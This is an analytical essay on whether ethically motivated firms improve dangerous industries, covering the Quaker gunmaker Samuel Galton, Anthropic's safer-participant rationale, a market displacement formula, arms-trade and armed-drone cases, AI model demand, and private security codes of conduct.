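# Did ethically motivated companies change the norms of the arms and surveillance industries?

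## What is the safer-participant argument, and what would show that it is right?

The safer-participant argument is that if someone will make a dangerous product anyway, it is better for a careful firm to be among those making and selling it. Versions of it have appeared in private security, spyware (software for breaking into other people's phones), arms and police technology and, most recently, artificial intelligence. An "ethically motivated entrant" is a firm, or a firm's new owner, that publicly gives restraint or harm reduction as a reason for being in such a market, whatever its actual motives.

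The argument over whether principled people should work in dangerous trades is older than most of these industries. Samuel Galton junior (1753–1832) ran a Birmingham gun business, the biggest in eighteenth-century Britain according to the historian Priya Satia, interviewed in Stanford News' *Great Britain’s need for guns, war supplies drove 18th-century industrialism*. He was also a Quaker, a member of the largely pacifist Religious Society of Friends. In 1790 the Friends' national Yearly Meeting told members to reason with anyone who made or sold "Instruments of War", and to cut off those who would not stop. Central England Quakers' *From the Archives* (2018) traces Galton's case through the minute books. Friends visited him and his father in 1795. His father gave up the business, but Galton refused, and in January 1796 he gave his meeting his reasons. The meeting stopped accepting his money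 in February and disowned him in August.

Samuel Galton gave several reasons for continuing to make guns. His family had done so for seventy years without complaint from the Society of Friends. All his capital was in the trade, and he could not leave until he found somewhere else to invest it. He argued that a consistent Quaker would also have to refuse to pay taxes, since taxes paid for war. *The Ancestry of Francis Galton*, a chapter in his grandson's biography, records this argument and his refusal to promise that he would ever stop. He also said that he did not control what buyers did with his guns. *Empire of Guns (review)* (Garrison and Garrison, 2019) quotes him asking whether the farmer who sows barley must answer for drunkenness, and concluding, "upon this Principle, who would be innocent?" He added that everyone in the Birmingham metal trades, even button makers, worked for war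 to some degree.

Satia, in *Featured Faculty Research*, thinks Galton was right on that last point. She argues that war was central to the first industrial revolution, and that by singling out one gunmaker the Quakers absolved Friends who profited from war less directly. But this defence only extends the guilt to others. Galton does not claim in any of these accounts that he was a more careful gunmaker than his rivals, or that a worse man would take his place. He certainly had room to be careful. *The Birmingham gun manufactory of Farmer and Galton and the slave trade* (Richards, 1972) traced the origins and growth of the family firm to the slave trade, so a gunmaker with scruples about his customers could have started with the slave traders.

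Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, makes the safer-participant argument, which Galton apparently did not make. The company regards AI as possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the company's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, calls this "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than "to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". It adds that commercial success gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

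Three years earlier, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) relied mainly on a different argument. It said that people who care about safety must have frontier models to study, because some dangers may appear only in the most capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. That is a reason to have a frontier model in the laboratory. Selling one requires a further argument, which the appeal to commercial influence is meant to supply.

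### The steps of the argument

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone will make and sell the product whether or not the entrant does.
2. The entrant behaves better than the firms it competes with.
3. It goes on behaving better once it has customers, investors and a payroll to satisfy.
4. Its presence improves the market, because it takes business from worse firms or because worse firms change their ways.

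The argument fails if any of these conditions is not met. For example, a careful firm that takes no business from competitors and influences no one only adds its own sales to the industry's total.

The safer-participant argument assumes that a firm cannot affect whether a product gets made but can affect how other firms make it. These assumptions are in some tension, but both can be true, since a buyer with ten possible suppliers may still learn from one of them what to ask for. Even so, the firm should explain how it would influence the others, and the claim that the product is inevitable needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. If five firms each enter because the other four are entering, their decisions together make the product inevitable.

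Even if a technology is "coming regardless", a company may also affect when it arrives. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began deployment once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company that holds a model back to avoid speeding up deployment evidently believes that its conduct can change the pace. The fair comparison is then between a world with the careful firm and a world where someone else releases the same product somewhat later.

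In *Anthropic*, a published note on the company's essay, the researcher Andy Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive for two other reasons. He saw no discussion of the strong incentives to accelerate that founders, funders and employees would all face, or of why other laboratories would take notice of safety work that Anthropic published. The second criticism is a little too strong. The essay does suggest that other developers may gain a reason to invest in safety research when it makes models more valuable to users, and it promises public commitments and outside evaluation. But it offers no evidence for these hopes about rivals, and whether rivals did follow has to be checked against the record. The first criticism has grown stronger with the appeal to commercial success, because the revenue that is supposed to give the firm influence over the industry also gives customers and investors influence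 over the firm.

### Making no difference, and making things less bad

Politicians who defend arms sales often make a weaker claim. In 2014, Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, responded that plenty of suppliers around the world sold the gas and that the police could have bought it from the United States. The philosopher James Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument, or more plainly, the no-difference argument. People who make it claim only that the victims are no worse off, because another seller would have filled the same order. It therefore requires only a rival as bad as the seller, not a worse one as the safer-participant argument does.

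Even the weaker claim is hard to establish. As Christensen points out, the seller must know not just that other suppliers exist, but how much they were offering, of what, when and at what price, and whether their governments might have refused the licence. A lower price alone makes a difference, because it leaves the regime with money to spend on more weapons or on something else. Whoever won the order probably won it on price or quality, so it is sensible to presume that the sale made a difference. In July 2015, less than a year after the tear gas, the British government issued an open licence that let a firm sell Hong Kong unlimited amounts of crowd-control ammunition and irritants. Licences of this type leave no record of the value sold, so the government can hardly know that the sales changed nothing.

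Christensen grants the seller all of this in his main reply. Even if the sale leaves the regime no better armed, the people the regime oppresses may reasonably see the sale as a sign that the seller does not care what happens to them, and being treated as if one does not matter is an injury. He calls this an expressed harm. It depends on how the victims reasonably interpret the act, so a seller who meant no contempt can still inflict it. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen extends the point to offers and to invitations to arms fairs. A regime that buys a set of weapons from one state will not buy the same set from another, so one sale replaces the other. But many states can make offers to the same regime at once, and each offer is a separate insult that adds to the harm, whoever else is selling.

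Christensen's argument works against Hammond but is weaker against the safer-participant argument. An expressed harm exists only where a victim experiences it, so a secret sale causes none, and it would be odd to conclude that a firm should sell secretly. More important, Christensen assumes for the sake of argument that the sale does no good that could outweigh the harm, which a careful entrant denies. For such a firm, the insult is one harm to weigh against the claimed benefit. The firm may be able to reduce that harm, since Christensen allows that an apology or explanation can change how people interpret an earlier act.

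### George the chemist and the worse actor

The philosopher Bernard Williams devised the standard example of the stronger claim in 1973, as part of a critique of utilitarianism. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, a family to support and few job prospects. A laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. He objects to such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the work zealously. For a utilitarian, it seems obvious that George should take the job, because he would support his family and slow the development of the weapons. Williams thought that any theory that makes this answer so obvious leaves out George's integrity, the fact that the life and convictions in question are his own.

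George's difficulty is an example of what is called the moral problem of worse actors. Someone of at least average decency is considering a bad act, and he can reliably foresee that if he refrains, someone worse will do it, with much worse results. Only one of them can do it at a time. One position is that a large enough difference in outcome can make the act permissible, perhaps even obligatory, though the act remains objectionable even then, and the difference counts for less as the forecast becomes less certain. This position lies between two simpler ones that fail in extreme cases. The first is that other people's conduct is never relevant to one's own, but if George's refusal would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths, it is hard to believe that this should count for nothing. The second is that only the results count, which would give a commander a duty to lead a massacre of a thousand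 villagers if his deputy would otherwise lead it and also break one more person's finger.

The safer-participant argument fits a company best when there is a single place to fill. When the Canadian firm Talisman gave up its stake in a Sudanese oil consortium under pressure from human rights campaigners, an Indian state company bought it. The argument fits badly when each new seller adds to the total supply. If every dealer who comes to a war zone puts more guns in the hands of fighters, a scrupulous dealer who joins them keeps nobody out. Software and AI models are closer to the guns than to the oil stake, because one firm's sale does not by itself prevent another's.

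George can also take the job and do it slowly, which a company can't. His value as a safer participant lies largely in being a worse weapons chemist than the other candidate. A firm that deliberately makes a poor product will soon lose its customers and its influence, and an AI developer whose case depends on being at the frontier has to build models about as capable as those it is worried about. A company therefore has to be safer through which customers it refuses, what safeguards it attaches and what it discloses.

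The middle position also leaves George with obligations. He should say openly that the work is bad, press for rules that would stop anyone from doing it, and help the people it harms. If instead he collects promotions and bonuses and then moves to a laboratory with an even worse programme, we may conclude that his scruples were never serious. The same test applies to a firm. Askell and colleagues do something close to admitting that the work is bad when they write that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does something close to pressing for rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He asks for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for the government to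 have the power to block a release. Such requests are some evidence of sincerity, especially when the rule would bind the firm that proposes it, as this one would. They are weaker evidence than a refused contract, because a proposal places little burden on a firm until a legislature adopts it, and a large firm may find compliance easier than its smaller rivals do.

### Better by whose standard?

A firm that claims to behave better needs a standard that it did not write. The most widely recognised one is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, a company should avoid causing or contributing to abuses. It should also carry out due diligence, which means looking for harm that its business may do, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked and reporting on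 it. It should help to remedy any harm it has caused or contributed to.

Under the Principles, a company whose customer or partner does harm should use whatever leverage it has. If it has none and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account the harm that leaving might do. A company could therefore have a reason to stay in a market if its competitors are worse. But the official commentary adds that good works elsewhere do not offset a failure to respect human rights in a company's own operations, so having worse competitors does not excuse what the company itself does in that market.

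In third-party certification, an outside auditor checks a firm against a written standard and issues, refuses or withdraws a certificate. The certificate's value depends on who pays the auditor, whether the auditor sees operations in the field or only manuals at head office, and whether a firm that fails loses any business. If no firm ever fails, a certificate is evidence only that the firm has written procedures.

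### Three outcomes

The entry of a careful firm may raise standards, end in capture or enlarge the market, and these can happen together.

An ethically motivated entrant raises standards if its practice becomes an industry norm, one that most firms in the market follow or that buyers and regulators expect of them. The evidence would be rivals who adopt the practice after the entrant does, even though it puts them at some disadvantage, and who keep to it when a valuable customer objects. Timing alone is not enough, because a scandal, a new law or a demand from a large buyer may have led the entrant and its rivals to change together. The evidence is stronger if the rivals copied a peculiar detail of the entrant's practice, or if a buyer wrote the entrant's terms into its own contracts. Published policies are weak evidence because a company can issue them without following them. Refused contracts,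 failed audits and customers cut off are better evidence of a norm.

Capture occurs when customers, investors or the need for revenue lead a firm to drop or reinterpret the limits it set when it entered the industry. Detecting it requires the firm's original limits, its current ones, and some knowledge of what happened in between. Not every change is capture, since a firm may find that a rule was pointless or blocked harmless work. Suspicion is reasonable when the change comes just before a contract that the old rule would have forbidden, or when the firm keeps a rule's wording but interprets it to forbid less. The best evidence against capture is revenue that the firm demonstrably gave up to keep a limit, because a limit that no customer has asked it to break is untested.

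Market growth is the fraction of the entrant's sales that nobody would otherwise have made. Evidence of it would include first-time buyers, falling prices, faster releases and a larger total volume of sales after the firm arrived. The firm's scruples can themselves create sales, because a police force that would never have dealt with a disreputable supplier may be glad to buy from a respectable one. Such a firm could improve the conduct of a whole industry and still leave more people under surveillance than before. Which effect is larger depends in part on the firm's replacement share, the fraction of its sales that replaces rivals' sales.

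### Why the evidence is scarce

These markets have only a handful of leading developers, so when two of them change a policy in the same year, no statistical method will reveal whether one caused the other to do it. Firms also decide for themselves whether to announce scruples. One that does probably already had unusual founders and patient investors, or it may have entered just when customers were starting to care. If it then behaves well, that shows little about how the next firm to make the same announcement will behave. Careful firms that went bankrupt are easy to overlook, which makes restraint seem less financially risky than it is.

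The customers are often police forces, armies and intelligence services, which do not publish what they buy. A firm that turned down a government may also be unable to name it, which leaves outsiders with only the firm's word that it refused. Court files, leaks and export records fill some of the gaps, but they come mostly from cases where something went wrong.

The last difficulty is that nobody can observe the same market without the entrant. The closest substitute is to study what happens when a firm changes hands, abandons a product or leaves the market. Galton, for example, left the gun trade for banking in 1804. His departure could in principle show whether the trade had depended on him, but only if we knew whose guns his customers bought instead, how soon, and at what price.

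## If a careful firm sells, how much does it displace a worse one?

To estimate what a market would have looked like without the careful firm, economists look at how strongly buyers and rival sellers respond to a lower price. Those responses determine how much of the firm's sales were taken from other sellers and how much went to people who would otherwise have bought less.

### The displacement formula

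Suppose rivals sell a total of Q units a year and a new firm adds q more, where q is small compared with Q. The extra supply lowers the price, so buyers purchase more and rivals sell less, because some of the rivals' output is no longer profitable. When the price falls by 1%, purchases rise by e_d percent (the elasticity of demand) and rivals' sales fall by e_s percent (the elasticity of supply).

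If the price falls by a small fraction x, purchases grow by e_d × x × Q and rivals' sales shrink by e_s × x × Q. The price stops falling once these two amounts together make room for the entrant's q units:

q = (e_d + e_s) × x × Q

Only the extra purchases are market growth. Dividing them by q gives market growth as a share of the entrant's sales, g:

g = e_d / (e_d + e_s)

The replacement share is 1 − g. A politician who claims that someone else will fill the order assumes g is zero, which is true only if buyers ignore the price or rivals can supply any amount at the going price. A campaigner who counts every sale as an additional weapon assumes g is one, which is true only if rivals would sell the same amount at any price.

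Now let h_e be the harm done per unit of the entrant's product, and h_r the harm per unit of the rival sales it displaces. The entrant adds q × h_e of harm and removes (1 − g) × q × h_r. Direct harm therefore falls only if

h_e < (1 − g) × h_r

If e_d = 0.5 and e_s = 1.5 (illustrative values, not market measurements), then g = 0.5/2 = 0.25, so three of every four units the entrant sells replace a rival's and one is new. The entrant reduces total harm only if its units are more than 25% less harmful than its rivals'. A firm whose units are 10% or 20% less harmful is a more ethical supplier than its rivals, but its entry still increases total harm.

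The relevant rivals are the ones that lose the business, and they may not be the worst in the market. A surveillance company that sells only to police forces with good records will mostly take sales from other companies that sell to such forces. Its h_r is then lower than the industry average, so the firm has to be better still. The formula also counts only the growth that comes from lower prices, so it leaves out any new buyers the firm attracts by being respectable.

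### A small firm's effect on its rivals

The calculation so far holds the rivals' conduct fixed, which is exactly what a firm that hopes to change industry norms does not expect. Let R be the rivals' remaining sales and Δh the change in their harm per unit. The full change in harm is then

q × h_e − (1 − g) × q × h_r + R × Δh

Suppose, again for illustration, that q = 10, R = 990, h_r = 1 and h_e = 0.8, with g still at 0.25. The entrant has 1% of the market. Its sales do 8 units of harm and displace sales that would have done 7.5, so direct harm rises by 0.5. This increase would be roughly cancelled if rivals' sales became 0.05% less harmful, and would roughly double, to about 1, if they became 0.05% more harmful, perhaps because rivals copied the entrant's technology without its safeguards.

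Even a perfectly harmless product would remove only 7.5 units of harm from a market that does about 1,000, so a small firm's effect on total harm depends almost entirely on how its rivals respond. No one could detect a 0.05% change in the harm an industry does, so the firm's supporters and critics can each assume the change went the way they prefer. Evidence about total harm will not settle the matter, but evidence about a particular practice that rivals adopted or a technique they copied might.

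### How far the elasticities can be trusted

Analysts of the same market can disagree about elasticities enough to change the conclusion, as they did in 2014 over Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline from the Canadian oil sands. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute used a model of this kind in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, with a demand elasticity of 0.2 and a supply elasticity of 0.13. The formula gives 0.61 for these values, so they found that each extra barrel of production would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels.

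Levi objected in *A New Keystone XL Paper is Probably Wrong* that the model treated oil as a textbook market without politics. Saudi Arabia might cut output to hold up the price, which would leave consumption nearly unchanged. He also pointed out that the supply elasticity came from a very steep part of one consultancy's supply curve. Raising it to 0.6, as the study did in a sensitivity test, lowers g to 0.25.

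Lazarus and Erickson replied in *A critique of our Keystone paper is probably not precisely correct, either* (2014) that a simple model at least lets other people see and change its assumptions. They accepted that if oil were much cheaper, the supply elasticity would be around 0.85, which puts g at about 0.19. So a cleaner oil producer would have to be somewhere between 19% and 61% less harmful per barrel to break even, and that range is wide even though oil has public prices and decades of data.

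Arms have neither a standard unit nor a public price, so *The demand for arms imports* (Tasiran and Smith, 2005) divides a measure of the value of arms imports by a measure of their volume and treats the result as a price. It finds a demand elasticity of about one across 52 countries between 1981 and 1999, twice the figure in the example above. If rivals' supply elasticity is still 1.5, which is a guess, g rises to 0.4 and the entrant must be more than 40% less harmful. The estimate of demand elasticity is rough. Errors in the volume figures distort the price in the opposite direction, which could make governments look more sensitive to price than they are.

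### States as buyers and sellers

The formula treats sellers as firms that respond to prices, but governments decide most large arms exports. In *The Economics of the International Arms Trade*, Levine, Sen and Smith modelled suppliers who care about both profit and what the recipient will do with its weapons. Such a supplier may refuse a profitable order, or fill an unprofitable one to keep an ally. A rival government's exports could therefore stay the same even if a careful seller's arrival lowers the price.

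Buyers also respond to one another. India's tensions with Pakistan and China drive its arms imports, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Morocco and Algeria also arm against each other. When a sale to one side of an arms race prompts the other to buy, total sales can grow by more than the entrant sold, so g can exceed one, which the formula does not allow.

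A weapon from one country is also an imperfect substitute for the same weapon from another, because the buyer gets the seller's political support along with the weapon. Spindel, in *Beyond Military Power*, argues that states transfer weapons to signal to friends and enemies how close their relationship is. Political scientists usually expect a state that depends on one supplier to look for others, since the supplier could exploit the dependence. Johnson (2020), in *Decision-Making in the Arms of a Dependent Relationship*, gives two reasons the state might not switch. A supplier that exploits a customer damages its business with current and future customers, and the dependence may reflect an alliance that suits both sides. Johnson tested these ideas on changes of supplier between 1955 and 2007 and found that the effect of dependence varied with the type of exporter and the type of weapon.

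Large orders also take years. *Separable and Semiparametric Network-based Counting Processes applied to the International Combat Aircraft* (Fritz, Thurner and Kauermann, 2020), which models deliveries of combat aircraft from 1950 to 2017, notes the long interval between order and delivery and the lengthy dealings between governments beforehand. A replacement share therefore has to be given for a particular date. A refused buyer may have nothing equivalent after five years but a full substitute after fifteen, and a war may begin and end in between.

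### What happened when the United States cut off customers

In 2019, Congress voted to halt weapons sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump administration officials answered that if the United States did not sell them arms, someone else would. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, examined that argument in *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) and concluded that buyers can change suppliers but that the change is often slow and expensive.

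How expensive it is to switch suppliers depends on the buyer's circumstances. The Center's list of factors, which comes largely from a 1988 book by Christian Catrina, includes how threatened the buyer feels, whether it can make weapons at home, how many suppliers it already has, and whether another supplier offers something comparable. The buyer also needs spare parts, training and maintenance. Advanced fighter aircraft are harder to replace than rifles, which are much alike and made in many countries. Few countries make such aircraft, and a new type needs its own mechanics and supply chain and may not work with the air force's existing equipment. Some buyers also pay for American weapons with American aid, which a new supplier may not match.

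Pakistan is the first of the Center's two cases. The United States repeatedly cut off military aid, notably over Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and after military coups. Pakistan bought almost nothing from the Soviet Union, the only other exporter with equally sophisticated weapons. It bought more from China, and those purchases peaked during American suspensions. During the Cold War, however, they were mostly small arms and other less advanced equipment. Pakistan still valued its American F-16 fighters and made some narrow concessions to keep them flying. China has since begun to offer much better weapons, including the JF-17 fighter, which the two countries produce together. George and colleagues put China's share of Pakistan's major arms imports at 80% in 2021–25, up from 73% in the previous five years.

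Turkey had built its forces around American and NATO equipment. When American supplies declined, it bought overwhelmingly from other NATO countries rather than turning sharply to America's rivals. That option narrowed when several EU countries suspended sales after Turkish operations against Kurdish groups in northern Syria. Turkey did buy a Russian air defence system, the S-400, and lost its place in the F-35 fighter programme as a result. It then held off activating the Russian system and pressed the United States to sell it more F-16s.

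These cases are good evidence against the idea that a refused ally will defect to Russia or China, but weaker evidence that refusal keeps weapons out of a buyer's hands. It makes little difference to someone under Turkish bombardment whether the replacement weapons came from an American rival or another NATO member. The American embargo of 1975–78, which followed Turkey's occupation of part of Cyprus, also spurred Turkey to invest in its own arms industry, and the imported share of its defence equipment has since fallen from 70% to 30%. The brief rests on desk research and a few interviews. Both of its cases are countries that have long relied on American equipment, where switching should be hardest, and it calls for statistical studies of what other buyers do.

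Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth* is a shorter version by a member of the Stimson team. Its title is stronger than the findings support, since the article acknowledges that partners "certainly can switch suppliers".

American officials defend arms sales by saying both that the buyer could easily go elsewhere and that the sales give the United States influence over the buyer. The Stimson Center points out that these defences conflict, because a buyer that can easily go elsewhere has little reason to do what its supplier wants. A careful firm that claims to be a safer participant has the same problem. A high replacement share makes its sales less harmful, but it also means that customers who dislike its usage restrictions can buy from someone else. The firm has most power to enforce restrictions when its product is hard to replace, which is also when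 its sales add most to what the customer can do. However, the Center says that narrow conditions are less likely than a full embargo to drive a buyer away.

### Armed drones

The strongest evidence that buyers do find another seller comes from armed drones. For years the United States sold them only to its closest allies because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among governments to limit the spread of missiles and drones, which China had not joined. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2017) found that the United States had exported armed drones to only one country, Britain, although it had also approved arming drones it had sold to Italy. China had reportedly exported them to ten countries, including Egypt, Iraq and Saudi Arabia, all close American defence partners. The researcher Justin Bronk told The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) that countries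 wanting armed drones "only had one choice: China".

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) studies the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy had no significant effect on whether it pursued or obtained them. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely than democracies to do both, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the export market. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site reporting on the research, 11 of the 18 countries that had acquired armed drones since 2010 had bought from China, and non-democracies had become over four times more likely than democracies to pursue them.

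American restraint may have delayed the spread of drones to non-democracies by several years. Researchers writing for Good Authority, a political science site, concluded that it had not stopped the spread because the demand "found a supplier in China" and, to a lesser extent, Israel. Supporters of American sales can take this history as proof that refusal was futile. But China's entry made non-democracies likelier to get drones, which means it enlarged the market rather than merely taking over sales that others would have made. Until then, "someone else will sell it" was largely untrue for these buyers.

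A new seller can take much of a rival's business and still leave far more of the product in the world, as Turkey did with armed drones. Turkey's drone industry began after the country failed to obtain American models, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Uncrewed military systems*, so an American refusal helped to create one of the world's most sought-after exporters. *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), by Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, reports that China's exports of large drones declined as Turkey took over the market. Buyers evidently switch readily between these suppliers. Yet the number of countries with such drones more than doubled over roughly the same period. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* counts more than forty, of which twenty-two acquired them after the start of 2021.

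Buyers that careful sellers refuse may also end up with suppliers worse than the average rival. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, observes that emerging arms exporters may feel less bound by norms of restraint, and gives the example of North Korea, which sells to states under international sanctions. A high h_r of this kind is the strongest argument for a careful seller to stay in the market. But the argument applies only if the seller is willing to supply those same customers, which makes it hard to keep calling the seller careful.

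### Russia's lost sales

Russia's exports of major arms fell by 64% between 2016–20 and 2021–25. *Seller's Remorse*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes Russia's difficulties to doubts about whether it can deliver, obstacles to payment, and customers' efforts to diversify or produce at home. Russia did not refuse to sell, but its case shows that buyers turn to other suppliers or to domestic production when a major supplier falters.

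India, Russia's largest customer, has gradually reduced its reliance on Russian arms. George and colleagues put Russia's share of Indian arms imports at 70% in 2011–15, 51% in 2016–20 and 40% in 2021–25. India's total imports fell by only 4% between the last two periods. If its imports in 2016–20 were 100 units, Russia's sales to it fell from 51 units to about 38, while other exporters' sales rose from 49 to about 58. Other exporters therefore made up roughly two-thirds of what Russia lost, and India's growing ability to make its own weapons accounts for part of the rest. Two-thirds may overstate the true replacement share, because France and Israel might have sold more to India anyway, but it is within the range that the illustrative elasticities suggest.

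Other customers imported less. Russia's exports fell largely because Algeria, China and Egypt bought less from it. China's total arms imports fell by 72% as it made more of its own weapons. Egypt now buys mainly from France, Germany and Italy, but its total imports fell by 51%. Algeria's fell by 78%, though it is secretive about its purchases and the true fall may be smaller. Egypt and Algeria had both bought heavily in the earlier period, so some of the decline may only mean that they had what they wanted. Still, these figures suggest that another exporter does not always fill the order.

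### Displacement among AI models

The replacement share is closest to what economists call a diversion ratio, which measures how demand moves between products when one changes in price or availability. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for such movements on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its previous Sonnet model fell, but use of competing models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta did not obviously change.

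*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis and found the same pattern for Anthropic's Sonnet models generally. Some successful models from Google and xAI did not immediately reduce the use of any other model. If these results are typical, a new model from a safety-focused company takes little business from its rivals.

They may not be typical. Daily use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold between January and April 2025, and in a market growing that fast, a rival's sales can rise even as it loses some it would otherwise have made. Some of the apparent growth may also have come from customers who had bought models elsewhere. And when an established company updates its product, the customers who switch are mostly its own, so their switching is little evidence of whose business the company took when it first entered the market.

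Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of demand, using daily differences between companies that host the same model, and found that it was just above one. The elasticity for the whole market should be lower, because their estimate includes customers who only switched hosts. A low elasticity would keep g down. But the estimate covers short-term responses to price, and a frontier developer attracts customers mainly with models that can do new things. The price of matching the best models of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers pay per unit of text has stayed roughly constant, because they keep moving to more capable models. The formula leaves out growth from new capabilities, because it assumes that the entrant sells more of what the market already offers.

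## Did codes of conduct change the private security industry?

A small firm's effect on a market depends mostly on how its rivals respond. Private security companies have been responding to one another for more than thirty years. They sell armed guards, military training and sometimes whole fighting units. A few early companies promised to choose their clients carefully. Later the industry wrote codes of conduct, and governments and human rights groups helped add auditors and a monitoring body. It is fairly easy to find out which companies signed the codes, but much harder to tell whether their guards hurt fewer people.

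### Choosing legitimate clients

Eeben Barlow, a former South African soldier, founded Executive Outcomes in 1989. In the 1990s the company fought for Angola's government against the rebel movement UNITA, and for Sierra Leone's against the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), which was notorious for cutting off civilians' hands. The company said that it worked only for legitimate governments, which in practice meant those that other governments recognised. This excluded rebels and warlords, but not the military junta that seized power in Sierra Leone in 1992 and hired the company in 1995.

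Within months the company had pushed the RUF back from the capital and out of the main diamond fields, and the country held elections in 1996. Civilians who had lived in fear of the RUF had good reason to be grateful. But a rule about which clients a company accepts does not govern what it does for them. The journalist Elizabeth Rubin reported that when the company's pilots complained that they could not tell rebels from civilians under the forest canopy, they were told to kill everybody.

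Gurkha Security Guards, a British firm, had come to Sierra Leone to train the army. After losing its commander in an ambush in early 1995, it declined to go on the offensive and gave up the job. Because of that refusal, the junta replaced it within months with Executive Outcomes, which was willing to attack. Whether Executive Outcomes was worse depends on how one weighs the people it killed against those the RUF would have gone on to mutilate.

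Sandline International, a British company run by the former army officer Tim Spicer, had a similar policy on clients, but two of its contracts with clients who met that policy ended in scandal. In 1997 the elected government of Papua New Guinea agreed to pay Sandline $36 million to help defeat separatists on the island of Bougainville. The country's army rebelled against the deal and threw the company out. The next year, despite a UN arms embargo, Sandline shipped about thirty tonnes of weapons to supporters of Sierra Leone's elected president, whom soldiers had overthrown. Sandline said British officials had approved, and an official inquiry found that Britain's envoy had given the plan a degree of approval, which he had no authority to do.

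South Africa restricted military work abroad in a 1998 law, and Executive Outcomes closed soon afterwards. Sandline closed in 2004, complaining of too little support from governments. Their rule about which clients to accept survived in the code of the industry's first trade association, which told members to work only for recognised governments, international organisations, charities and lawful companies. So the rule did spread, but it excludes hardly any customer that a respectable company would want.

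### What IPOA could do about Blackwater

Doug Brooks, who had studied private military companies in Sierra Leone, set up that first association, the International Peace Operations Association (IPOA), in Washington in 2001. The British Association of Private Security Companies (BAPSC) followed in 2006. One of its founding members was Aegis Defence Services, Spicer's next company, which had won a $293 million Pentagon contract in Iraq in 2004. If IPOA had turned Aegis down, as reported, the rejection did not keep the company from joining another association.

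The political scientist Renée de Nevers assessed both associations in *(Self) Regulating War?* (2009). She identified what had made self-regulation work in other industries, then examined whether private security had the same features. She concluded that the industry could not regulate itself effectively without help from states and other outsiders. For a code to work, someone must be able to check whether members follow it, and members who break it must lose something they value. The chemical industry, which wrote its own code in the 1980s, at least had factories that inspectors and neighbours could find. Security contractors in Iraq worked in places where few outsiders could follow them, and neither association had inspectors.

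By then IPOA had already faced its hardest case, which involved Blackwater, a member since 2004. On 16 September 2007, Blackwater guards protecting American diplomats opened fire in Nisour Square, Baghdad, and killed 17 Iraqi civilians. On 8 October, IPOA's executive committee authorised an independent review of whether the company's procedures were enough to ensure compliance with the code. Blackwater resigned two days later, which ended the review, and later backed a new institute of its own.

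IPOA could have done no more than expel Blackwater. Expulsion would have mattered only if customers cared about membership, and the State Department renewed Blackwater's Baghdad contract in April 2008. The code had also done little to restrain the company while it was a member. Congressional staff reported in October 2007 that Blackwater had recorded 195 shooting incidents in Iraq since 2005, and that its guards had fired first in more than 80% of them.

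The State Department, as the customer, changed how contractors worked far more than IPOA did. After Nisour Square it put its own agents on Blackwater's convoys and cameras in the vehicles. In 2009 American contractors lost their immunity from Iraqi law, and Blackwater lost the Baghdad contract after Iraq refused it a licence. These changes came before companies signed the international code of conduct in 2010, and fighting in Iraq had also declined by then, so a fall in shootings would not by itself show that the code worked.

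### How the later system works

The Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross had begun talks on private military companies in 2006, and Nisour Square made the talks more urgent. In 2008, seventeen states, including the United States, Britain, China and Iraq, agreed on the Montreux Document. The document, which is not a treaty, restates what international law already requires of states that hire these companies, host them or serve as their home base. It also adds some seventy recommended practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it.

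In November 2010, 58 private security companies signed the International Code of Conduct in Geneva. The code limits their use of force largely to self-defence and the defence of others, and forbids torture, trafficking and sexual exploitation. Signatories must vet and train their staff, report incidents and give outsiders a way to complain. Blackwater, by then called Xe Services, was among the first to sign.

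Members of the International Peace Operations Association (IPOA), a trade group, had mostly policed themselves. By contrast, the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA), which began work in Geneva in 2013, gives governments, companies and civil society groups four board seats each. It monitors companies, handles complaints about them and can suspend or expel them.

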